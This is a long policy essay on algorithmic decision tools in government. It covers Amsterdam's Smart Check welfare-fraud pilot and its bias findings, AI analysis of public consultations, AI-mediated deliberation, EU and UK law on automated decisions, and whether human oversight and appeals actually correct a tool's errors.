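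The first three rows suggest bias against foreigners, but the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. This is the conflict between measures that Chouldechova proved for COMPAS. Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The team also tested the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

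To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. Past cases that had deserved investigation now counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. The developers did the reverse for cases with nothing wrong. This almost equalised the share of wrongful flags between the two groups, but it also widened a gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city hadn't looked for.

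In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the new version. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, because 1,600 applications produce few wrongful flags in each group.

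The city's own summary, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable to the model. It reports that Smart Check appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination.

### Who had the power to stop it

The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives, advised the city on welfare. Staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, explaining the data and the bias tests. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It said that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using people's data without democratic control. It also called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would have to score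 about 1,550 honest applicants to find 48 dishonest ones.

The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application, and that many errors worth correcting aren't fraud. But some members objected to the project's purpose as much as its method. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and the burden of reporting every change in circumstances. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

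The developers dropped age and several other variables, and the project continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have supported it because there was "too much emotion in that group". This is an example of an official treating participation as biased. He added that the members feared another scandal, which was reasonable so soon after the childcare benefits affair. After the pilot, de Koning himself said that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

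Elected councillors had even less influence on the design. They learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the council was "being informed" instead of being asked to vote. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, as de Zwart had recommended. Councillors requested a technical briefing, and on 17 April 2024 they agreed with his decision.

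The alderman, Groot Wassink, had the formal power, but the elected council influenced him without voting. He later explained that a biased pilot would have been very hard to justify and that other parties "would have rightly criticized me". The benefit recipients couldn't put the same pressure on him. They could get a variable removed, but they had too little power by Lafont's standard, which requires that citizens can get a decision reconsidered.

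According to openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing Smart Check. This is fair with respect to the design changes, but the decision to stop depended on a bias test that the city had set for itself. If the model had passed, the city would probably have carried on, even though the Participation Council's objections about privacy and proportion would have been just as strong.

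The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, before the final vote, because an evaluation found that the arrangement wasn't working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the dispute caused it. National law requires cities to involve welfare recipients, so Amsterdam consulted their organisations informally for a year and then set up a new advisory council.

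Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) requires the new council to give its advice within six weeks, with one extension of up to four weeks. The city's executive may ignore late advice to avoid delaying decisions. The old council gave its verdict on Smart Check about six months after the first presentation, so it might have missed such a deadline. Former members of that council can't join the new one. This rule is meant to give other people a turn, but it also excludes those who remember the dispute. In return, the executive must explicitly weigh advice that arrives on time and provide staff to help the members.

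About eight months later, the city opened the new council to people with relevant experience or expertise who are neither claimants nor their representatives. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets a target of at least six of a maximum of twelve seats for claimants and their organisations. Rotterdam relies only on experts for advice on algorithms, with four academics sitting on its Algoritmeadviesraad under a professor of public innovation. Experts may be better than claimants at spotting a flaw in reweighted data, as de Zwart did, but they are less likely to know what an unannounced home visit is like.

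In one respect Smart Check made it easier for claimants to take part. The Participation Council could object to the use of age because the developers had written down their variables, whereas nobody has a list of what makes caseworkers suspect a claimant. The project also produced figures on caseworkers' bias. Van der Vliet said her group had always called the existing system discriminatory. Yet after abandoning the algorithm, the city went back to relying on caseworkers and repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

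The public record is also incomplete. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the tool as out of use. Officials last changed the entry in September 2025, but it still says that the model can choose applications for investigation better than staff can. A resident who read it would learn what the city had hoped for, but not how the pilot turned out.

### Is consultation slow and unrepresentative?

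Officials who complain that public consultation is slow have some evidence. In the early 2000s, American patients and doctors disagreed about how to allocate donated kidneys, partly because the system seemed unfair to older people. Many rounds of public consultation led to a new formula, which weighed ten factors and won praise from both doctors and patient groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the process took 20 years, during which patients were waiting for kidneys.

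Careful deliberation is also expensive. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that a citizens' assembly, which brings together a varied group of people to study a question, can often include only 100 to 200 participants and may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Open meetings cost less, but the people who speak at them may differ greatly from everyone else. In *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick matched speakers in the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston to public records. Speakers were more likely than other residents to be older, male, homeowners and long-established in the area. Only about 15% spoke in favour of new housing, far below its support among the general public. A follow-up study found that speakers were just as unrepresentative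 when meetings moved online during the pandemic.

An official who counted the speakers would therefore misjudge what the town wanted. But this is mainly an argument against open meetings. A city can invite people at random, pay them for their time, or go and ask tenants. It may also want an unrepresentative group. The Participation Council, for example, gave welfare recipients far more seats than their share of the population because they would suffer most from a bad tool.

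Algorithms can be slow and expensive too. Smart Check took about four years from the first designs to the end of the pilot, and the city estimated it had spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. The Participation Council's six months were a small part of that time, and if the city had taken the council's advice, it would have saved whatever it spent afterwards.

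### Using AI to read what the public writes

Governments that find consultation slow can use language models to process the responses, and some now do. The British government has developed a tool called Consult, which looks for recurring themes in the answers to each question and sorts every response into them. Its first live test was on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as botox and lip fillers. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations.

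The main reasons ministers give are money and time. Departments often pay contractors to analyse responses, and the British government hopes to save millions of pounds, according to Think Digital Partners' *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations* (2025). Jenni Minto, Scotland's public health minister, told DIGIT that the tool let officials get to the policy questions faster while "remaining confident that we have heard the strong views expressed by respondents".

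French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) evaluated the Scottish test and gave Consult an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1 for sorting responses into themes. An F1 score combines precision ($P$), the share of the tool's labels that are right, with recall ($R$), the share of the right labels that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose expert reviewers attach 100 theme labels to a batch of responses, and the tool attaches 90, of which 72 match theirs. Its precision is 0.80, its recall 0.72 and its F1 score about 0.76. It has missed 28 labels and added 18 wrong ones. These mistakes can largely cancel out in the totals, and in the Scottish test Consult ranked the themes by popularity almost exactly as the reviewers did.

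Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports a median review time of 23 seconds. The reviewers were checking labels that Consult had already assigned, so some of their agreement may have been deference. A comparison with people who sorted the responses without seeing the tool's answers would be more convincing. Experts can disagree about what a rambling paragraph means, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

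In a consultation, unlike a vote, the most useful response may be one that nobody else sent. Suppose 1,500 people write that botox should be safer, while one nurse points out that the proposed definition would accidentally ban a treatment for burn scars. If the tool files her response under "safety", the ranking of themes will be correct and the F1 score will barely change, but officials may never see the comment that should have changed the law.

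Officials can read the nurse's comment if they look for it. The UK government says they will always check the themes and how the tool sorts responses, using a searchable dashboard with filters. However, it also said in 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response individually. Some consultations receive hundreds of thousands of responses, and where contractors already read them, officials may lose little by switching to a tool. The change would matter more in a small consultation, where policy staff would otherwise have read the responses themselves.

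Some American agencies have gone further and used AI, or planned to use it, to revise and write regulations. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had built an AI tool to find regulations to repeal, aiming to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The housing department had used it on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool had sometimes mistaken correct legal language for an error. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the transport department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer had told staff he wanted rules that were "good enough".

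Faster drafting could make public participation look slower even if it takes no longer than before. If officials spend ten months writing a rule and the public then has two months to comment, the comment period takes up a sixth of the total time. If a language model produces the draft in a week, the same comment period takes up about nine-tenths, and an impatient minister will see the public as the main cause of delay. AI could plausibly weaken support for consultation in this way, but so far this is only a prediction.

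### What people want from public algorithms

A German study, *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, gives some support to any politician who thinks that voters don't mind being left out. In two surveys, more than 3,000 people repeatedly chose between two imaginary algorithms, with the option of rejecting both. The algorithms predicted burglaries or skin cancer, and differed in cost, how many cases they caught, who could examine how they worked, and whether the people affected had a say in the design. The researchers used these choices to work out how much people valued each feature.

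Effectiveness mattered most. In the first survey, people valued letting the police see how a burglary algorithm worked about as much as catching 4.5 more burglaries in every 100. Involving the people affected also made an algorithm more popular, but it didn't seem to matter whether the developers only asked for their opinions or needed their consent. People even preferred an algorithm that caught 10% of burglaries, with no transparency or involvement, to having no algorithm.

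The researchers call such gains in effectiveness small, but the weakest burglary algorithm in the survey caught only 5% of burglaries, so another 4.5 percentage points would nearly double its success rate. The choices also included no false-alarm rates. Most respondents could expect to benefit from fewer burglaries without living in a neighbourhood where the police would stop them more often.

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compares people who receive welfare with people who don't. The researchers asked 987 Americans to choose between public servants, who would decide a welfare claim in eight weeks, and an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. People answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage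 points more wrongful rejections for each week saved.

In a second study, of 1,462 people in Britain, the figure was 5 points. The difference may be due to the shorter total wait in the British version, where a week was a quarter of the wait instead of an eighth. The British participants slightly preferred public servants even when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate.

In both countries claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by nearly six points on average. In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to accuracy, so claimants weren't simply more worried about mistakes. But claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, which is surprising because claimants are the ones who have to wait for the money.

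A six-point gap on a 100-point scale is modest, but it could still mislead a government that relied on the overall average. If non-claimants average 52 and claimants 46, and there are four non-claimants for every claimant, the overall average is just under 51. That is slightly in favour of AI, although the people who need the benefit lean against it.

Officials can't easily correct for this by imagining themselves in a claimant's position. In the American study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points. In the British one, they were still wrong by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Having claimed benefits in the past, or knowing someone who had, made no detectable difference. British claimants, by contrast, predicted the views of non-claimants almost exactly. These results are a good reason to ask claimants directly,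 as Amsterdam did. Telling people that they could appeal to a human did not significantly change their preferences.

People may also stay away if AI runs the consultation. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described online public discussions to 1,850 Germans and randomly varied whether a human or an AI would do tasks such as summarising arguments, checking facts and choosing participants. When a human did the task, 47.4% were willing to take part, compared with 40.0% when an AI did it. The share who expected a good discussion fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. They call this the AI penalty.

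The penalty was larger among people who thought AI was risky for society and smaller among those who saw advantages in it or used it often. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference. This pattern would be a particular problem if a city used AI to run a forum about the city's own algorithms, because the people most worried about AI would be the least likely to come. But the experiment measured only reactions to a description. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI moderator might change their mind after trying a good one, or might attend anyway if the forum were about their own welfare benefits.

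### AI as a mediator

Despite these doubts, AI could help more people deliberate together. The best-known experiment used the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who wrote about reaching agreement through discussion. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom helped to build it, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
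2. A language model drafts a number of statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and shows the winning statements to the group.
5. The members rank those statements and write criticisms of the most popular one. The system then produces revised versions, and they vote again.

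Suppose five people discuss the voting age. Two rank lowering it first, a trial in local elections second and keeping the current age last. Two have the opposite order. The fifth prefers the trial, then lowering the age. Only one person ranks the trial first, but it would win three votes to two against either alternative alone. A system that compares the options in pairs can therefore pick a compromise that a count of first choices would miss.

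In the experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators. The groups were less divided afterwards, and each round took about 15 minutes. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the criticisms gave minorities more than their proportional weight. Some people would see this as a fault and others as a safeguard. Somebody has to choose the method for combining the rankings, and that choice affects whose view prevails.

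The experiments also leave out much of what makes public deliberation difficult. The groups were small, so although the method might work for thousands of people at once, these results don't establish that. The system doesn't recruit people or manage a live argument, and agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on whose benefits to cut. As Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out, much of this research studies people who have been paid or required to take part, so it can't show who would stay away.

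Besides reaching agreement, deliberation is also meant to help people accept decisions they dislike. Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could help with this. In an experiment with 181 online workers, some spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on subjects such as the minimum wage. Some then explored a chart of other participants, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support a proposal. They could click on a person to hear part of that person's interview. Everyone saw decisions that went against their preferences.

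People who explored the chart thought the process was more legitimate, trusted it more and understood other people's views better. But they weren't consistently more curious about those people or more willing to engage with them, perhaps because hearing opposing views also made the divisions more obvious.

This result could help a government that has listened and must still disappoint someone, but also one that wants to seem to listen, since the participants felt better about the process without having any more power over the outcome. Amsterdam's Participation Council, by contrast, got several variables removed but still refused to take any further part in the project.

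### Does adopting algorithms reduce participation?

None of these studies shows that adopting an algorithm reduces citizen participation. In *Participatory Governance in the Digital Age*, Dean (2023) argues most directly that it could, because much participation depends on officials having discretion. In Chicago, for example, residents and police officers decided together what the police should do in the neighbourhood. If a central system determines where officers go, they have no decision left to share with residents.

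Dean expects the kind of participation to change more than the amount. Citizens would contribute less before a decision and put more effort into checking it and its results afterwards. Smart Check only partly fits this pattern, because the Participation Council gave its advice more than a year before the pilot, while the elected council mostly judged the results. Dean's article is a conceptual survey, and he doesn't measure whether this shift has happened.

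Researchers could measure the effect on citizen participation by following cities that adopted similar algorithmic tools in different years, along with some that never did. They would need to count how often each city consulted people, how many took part, and how often the city changed or dropped a plan as a result. The last count is needed because a city could hold more consultations than ever, using AI to summarise the responses, without changing any of its plans.

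## Whether human oversight and appeal restore judgement

Citizens who had no say in choosing an algorithmic tool may still be able to challenge decisions made about them with it. Most law on these tools relies on a compromise in which the agency uses the tool for consistency, an official who can override it stays responsible for the decision, and the citizen gets reasons and a right of appeal.

When this arrangement works well, the tool, the official and the right of appeal make up for each other's weaknesses. The tool treats routine cases alike. The official can notice a bereaved mother whose circumstances the form doesn't cover, and is accountable for what happens to her. If both get her case wrong, she can read the reasons and contest them. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, the official catches 70 of the errors, and half of the other 30 people appeal and win. That leaves 15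 errors, without anyone having to settle whether people or machines judge better. But this depends on officials catching most errors without adding their own, and on people appealing.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts "solely" automated decisions, but allows them where a national law authorises them and also protects people's rights. An agency could apparently also avoid the restriction by having an official sign each result.

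The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in its first ruling on the article, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said the lender had made the decision.

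The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, treats a credit score as a decision in itself if it plays a "determining role" in whether a lender grants a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

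Under the ruling, how far the score settled the decision matters more than whether a person signed it. A benefits office whose staff refuse nearly everyone with a high risk score could therefore fall under Article 22. But the court set no figure for a "determining role", and staff might follow a tool closely because it is usually right.

Austria's public employment service developed a tool to estimate jobseekers' prospects of finding work, and the data protection authority banned it in 2020. After a higher court ordered a fresh review, the Federal Administrative Court found the tool lawful on 1 September 2025 because advisers kept full authority to decide, according to Eurofound (2025). PPC Land reports that the judges also relied on the advisers' power to override the tool. However, having that power is weak evidence that advisers would have used it. The question no longer has practical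 importance in Austria, since the service had to delete the tool's data after the ban and has abandoned the project, as The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports.

Article 22 itself may change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objects that the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. In March, the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early compromise among member states that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations over the final law were still to come. The existing article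 remains in force until those negotiations finish.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows machines alone to make most significant decisions, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The person affected must be told about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The act counts a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so a token signature no longer avoids these duties. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as "meaningful" involvement, which gives them considerable power over how strong the safeguard is.

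### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act tries to make the official's check effective. It classes many tools for benefits, policing and courts as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee these tools must be able to interpret the results, override them and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

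These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that matter here, partly because technical standards were late. For tools already in use by that date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly sooner. An authority that introduces a risk score in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without the oversight the act requires. The same amendments weakened the duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

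Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the act for making the companies that provide the tools responsible for ensuring that overseers are aware of automation bias. They argue that this doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A company can add a warning to the screen, but the agency decides how much time an official has for each case. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because a court can't easily establish what an official was thinking when she accepted a result. Even an explicit warning doesn't guarantee caution, since the face match that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams carried one in capital letters.

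The act has a stricter rule for remote facial identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police where they consider this disproportionate. A second check would catch some careless mistakes, but it would help less when the wrong person looks like the suspect, as Williams did.

### Reasons that people can check

An appeal is of little use to people who can't find out why the decision went against them. Article 86 of the AI Act gives them a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear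 what anyone can demand before then.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that a company must therefore explain intelligibly how it used a person's data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The case concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract.

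A plain explanation of a program may still be wrong about what it does, and finding the error can require the source code. Spain's government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio found that it was turning away some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, and lower courts accepted its arguments about intellectual property and security. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to provide the code, and linked such access to citizens' ability to scrutinise public decisions in a digital democracy.

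BOSCO applies written rules, so a programmer can compare its code with the law. With a risk score or language model, outsiders would learn much less from the code alone and would also need the model and its test results. The organisation that fought the case also needed seven years to do it, and a pensioner who had lost a few euros a month would hardly have done so alone.

### Green's case against human oversight

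Ben Green argues that most of these laws rest on a false assumption, namely that people can do the checking. Besides the 20 policies in his survey that restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise officials' discretion and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines it precisely, but Green finds three requirements in them. He argues that each is either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to meet:

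- **Officials must be able to disagree with the tool.** Many already can, but they tend to override it in the wrong cases. London police reviewing face matches judged them correct at three times the true rate.
- **Officials must understand the tool.** In experiments, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and seeing how a model worked made them worse at noticing its errors.
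- **Officials must weigh everything relevant.** Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Risk scores also lead people to give risk more weight against other considerations, often without realising it.

Green also points out a basic difficulty. Agencies adopt tools because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the tools' mistakes. A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Let $e$ be the share of results that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong results that the official corrects, and $f$ the share of right results that she wrongly changes. If both kinds of error matter equally, her check reduces the total only when

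$$ec > (1-e)f$$

The more accurate a tool is, the fewer of its correct decisions an official can wrongly change before her review adds more errors than it removes. Suppose the tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. An official who corrects 40 of them but wrongly changes 5% of the other 900 adds 45 errors, so the total rises to 105. If the tool gets only 20 cases wrong, wrongly changing 5% of the other 980 adds 49 errors, so her review increases the total even if she corrects all 20.

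Green also argues that oversight makes bad tools look acceptable and shifts the blame for them to junior staff. Austria's employment service praised its tool as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. After the Williams arrest, Detroit's police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation, although he had earlier acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective made serious mistakes, but he hadn't chosen the software.

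Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, where Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the risk score. Judges have no reason to consult a score unless it may change a sentence, and if it may, the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough to do so.

### Testing the official and the tool together

Green would make agencies justify a tool before they adopt it. They would first rule out uses that violate basic rights no matter how accurate the tool is, and he includes facial recognition by police among these. For other uses, the tool's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the tool has performed in open, rigorous tests.

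| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool decides | People decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy tool | People decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with a tool would have to test them together. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test before adoption. He suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the tool, and continued monitoring after adoption. After the experiments, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. His model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

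Amsterdam did much of this voluntarily with Smart Check, and the pilot gave the city good reason to stop. But such tests take time and money. Caputo notes that American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Members of the public asked to approve each one could be overwhelmed and might start signing reports as casually as officials sign results. Caputo argues that audits would let the cost of oversight grow more slowly than the number of decisions, because one evaluation of a system can cover many decisions. However, an audit of the software alone wouldn't measure whether officials catch its mistakes.

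### Replies to Green

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a real technical fault that had caused the county's screening tool to show some wrong scores. Staff changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They didn't know about the fault, but they could form their own view of the case from the caller's allegations and the family's records. Green acknowledges the study but cites a larger body of research that suggests the opposite.

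Another reply to Green is that he sometimes asks too much of officials. Oversight can be worth having even when many overrides are mistaken, if the official and the tool together do better than the tool would alone. The judge in the Wisconsin bail trial met that standard, although most judges in the large mid-Atlantic city would have done better by following their tool. Whether oversight helps therefore depends on the particular tool and its users. This supports Green's demand for testing, but not a general presumption that oversight fails.

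Defenders of algorithms can also object that Green leaves the decision to people alone when the evidence is doubtful, even though people's unaided judgement may never have passed a test either. If a benefits office refuses claims inconsistently, delaying a better tool harms the people it would have helped. Green could answer that a new tool should meet a higher standard because it can spread one error across a whole country. The strength of both arguments depends on how bad current decisions are, so the agency should measure those too.

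Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. Someone who thinks the state owes a claimant an answerable decision-maker will want an official involved even if the official corrects few errors. This argument works only if the official can answer for the result. Australia's aged care delegates would not meet this condition, because they can't depart from the tool.

### Why approval is not correction

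Human involvement makes automated decisions more acceptable, at least to officials. *AI in the Public Eye* describes a Finnish experiment in which 932 civil servants considered automated assessments of what help a family needs from child welfare services. The researchers randomly varied whether the authority disclosed the algorithm and whether a person took part in the decision. Disclosure and human involvement each made participants see the decision as considerably more legitimate.

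The experiment couldn't show whether human involvement made the assessments more accurate, because participants were judging a description. If officials reviewed every assessment in two offices, but one corrected eight of every ten errors and the other signed everything, participants told only about the review would approve of both offices equally. Civil servants may also value human involvement partly because the human is someone like them. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment with members of the public, whom they expected to be more reluctant to delegate decisions to an algorithm.

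Perceived legitimacy still has some value, since people may cooperate more readily with an authority they accept. But if an ineffective check raises perceived legitimacy, people have less reason to complain about a bad tool. The Finnish result is therefore as consistent with Green's second charge as with the case for oversight.

### Who appeals

Appeals could correct what officials miss, but few people use them. The clearest figures come from Medicare Advantage, an American scheme in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover, mainly for older people. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), by the health research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded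 at least in part. Similarly, claimants of Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, have appealed fewer than one in ten decisions but won roughly two-thirds of the tribunal hearings.

As with Australia's aged care reviews, the success rate among people who appeal can't be applied to everyone who was refused. Some people win because they produce new evidence, which doesn't mean the original decision was careless. But it would be surprising if nearly everyone with a good case had appealed. If officials in the opening example caught only 20 of the tool's 100 errors, and a tenth of the other 80 people appealed with an 80% success rate, appeals would correct about six decisions and leave 74 wrong.

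The outcome of an appeal also depends on whether the person has help. Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn found in *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (1989) that having a representative raised the chance of winning a British social security appeal from 30% to 48%. The study is old and relied on statistical adjustment for differences between cases. Still, it suggests that a right of appeal helps most when people can find an adviser, and those who are ill, homeless or unable to read a decision letter are often the least likely to find one.

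A single appeal can help thousands of people if it exposes a fault in a shared program and the agency then corrects every affected case. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled in individual Robodebt cases that averaged income couldn't prove a debt, but the government neither challenged those rulings in court nor stopped the scheme. Most people who received a demand never heard of the rulings. Agencies could rely less on complaints by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, which would also give them a better estimate of the error rate.

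### Conditions for oversight to work

The evidence suggests five conditions for an official's check to be worth something.

- **Authority.** She must be able to change the result in either direction, and for any good reason. A power only to correct the data, like the one Australia's aged care assessors got in June 2026, isn't enough.
- **Time.** An official with 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can do 24. An agency that budgets for 40 has decided that she will skip some checks, whatever its policy requires.
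- **Independent information.** She needs evidence that didn't come from the tool, as the Allegheny staff had. Recording her own view before she sees the result also helps, and Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions.
- **No penalty for dissent.** If overriding the tool requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval, while agreeing requires one click, agreement is the easier choice. An agency can reduce the difference by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where she agreed. It must also not punish her for a reasonable override that turns out badly.
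- **Recorded overrides.** The agency should record each override, the reason for it and, where possible, what happened afterwards. It can then check whether overrides improve decisions and whether officials make exceptions more readily for some groups than for others.

Records of overrides don't show which errors officials missed. Airports measure how often baggage screeners miss weapons by occasionally displaying a fake image of one on the X-ray machine. A benefits agency could similarly slip test files with deliberately wrong recommendations into officials' work, and count how many they catch before any real claimant depends on their checks.
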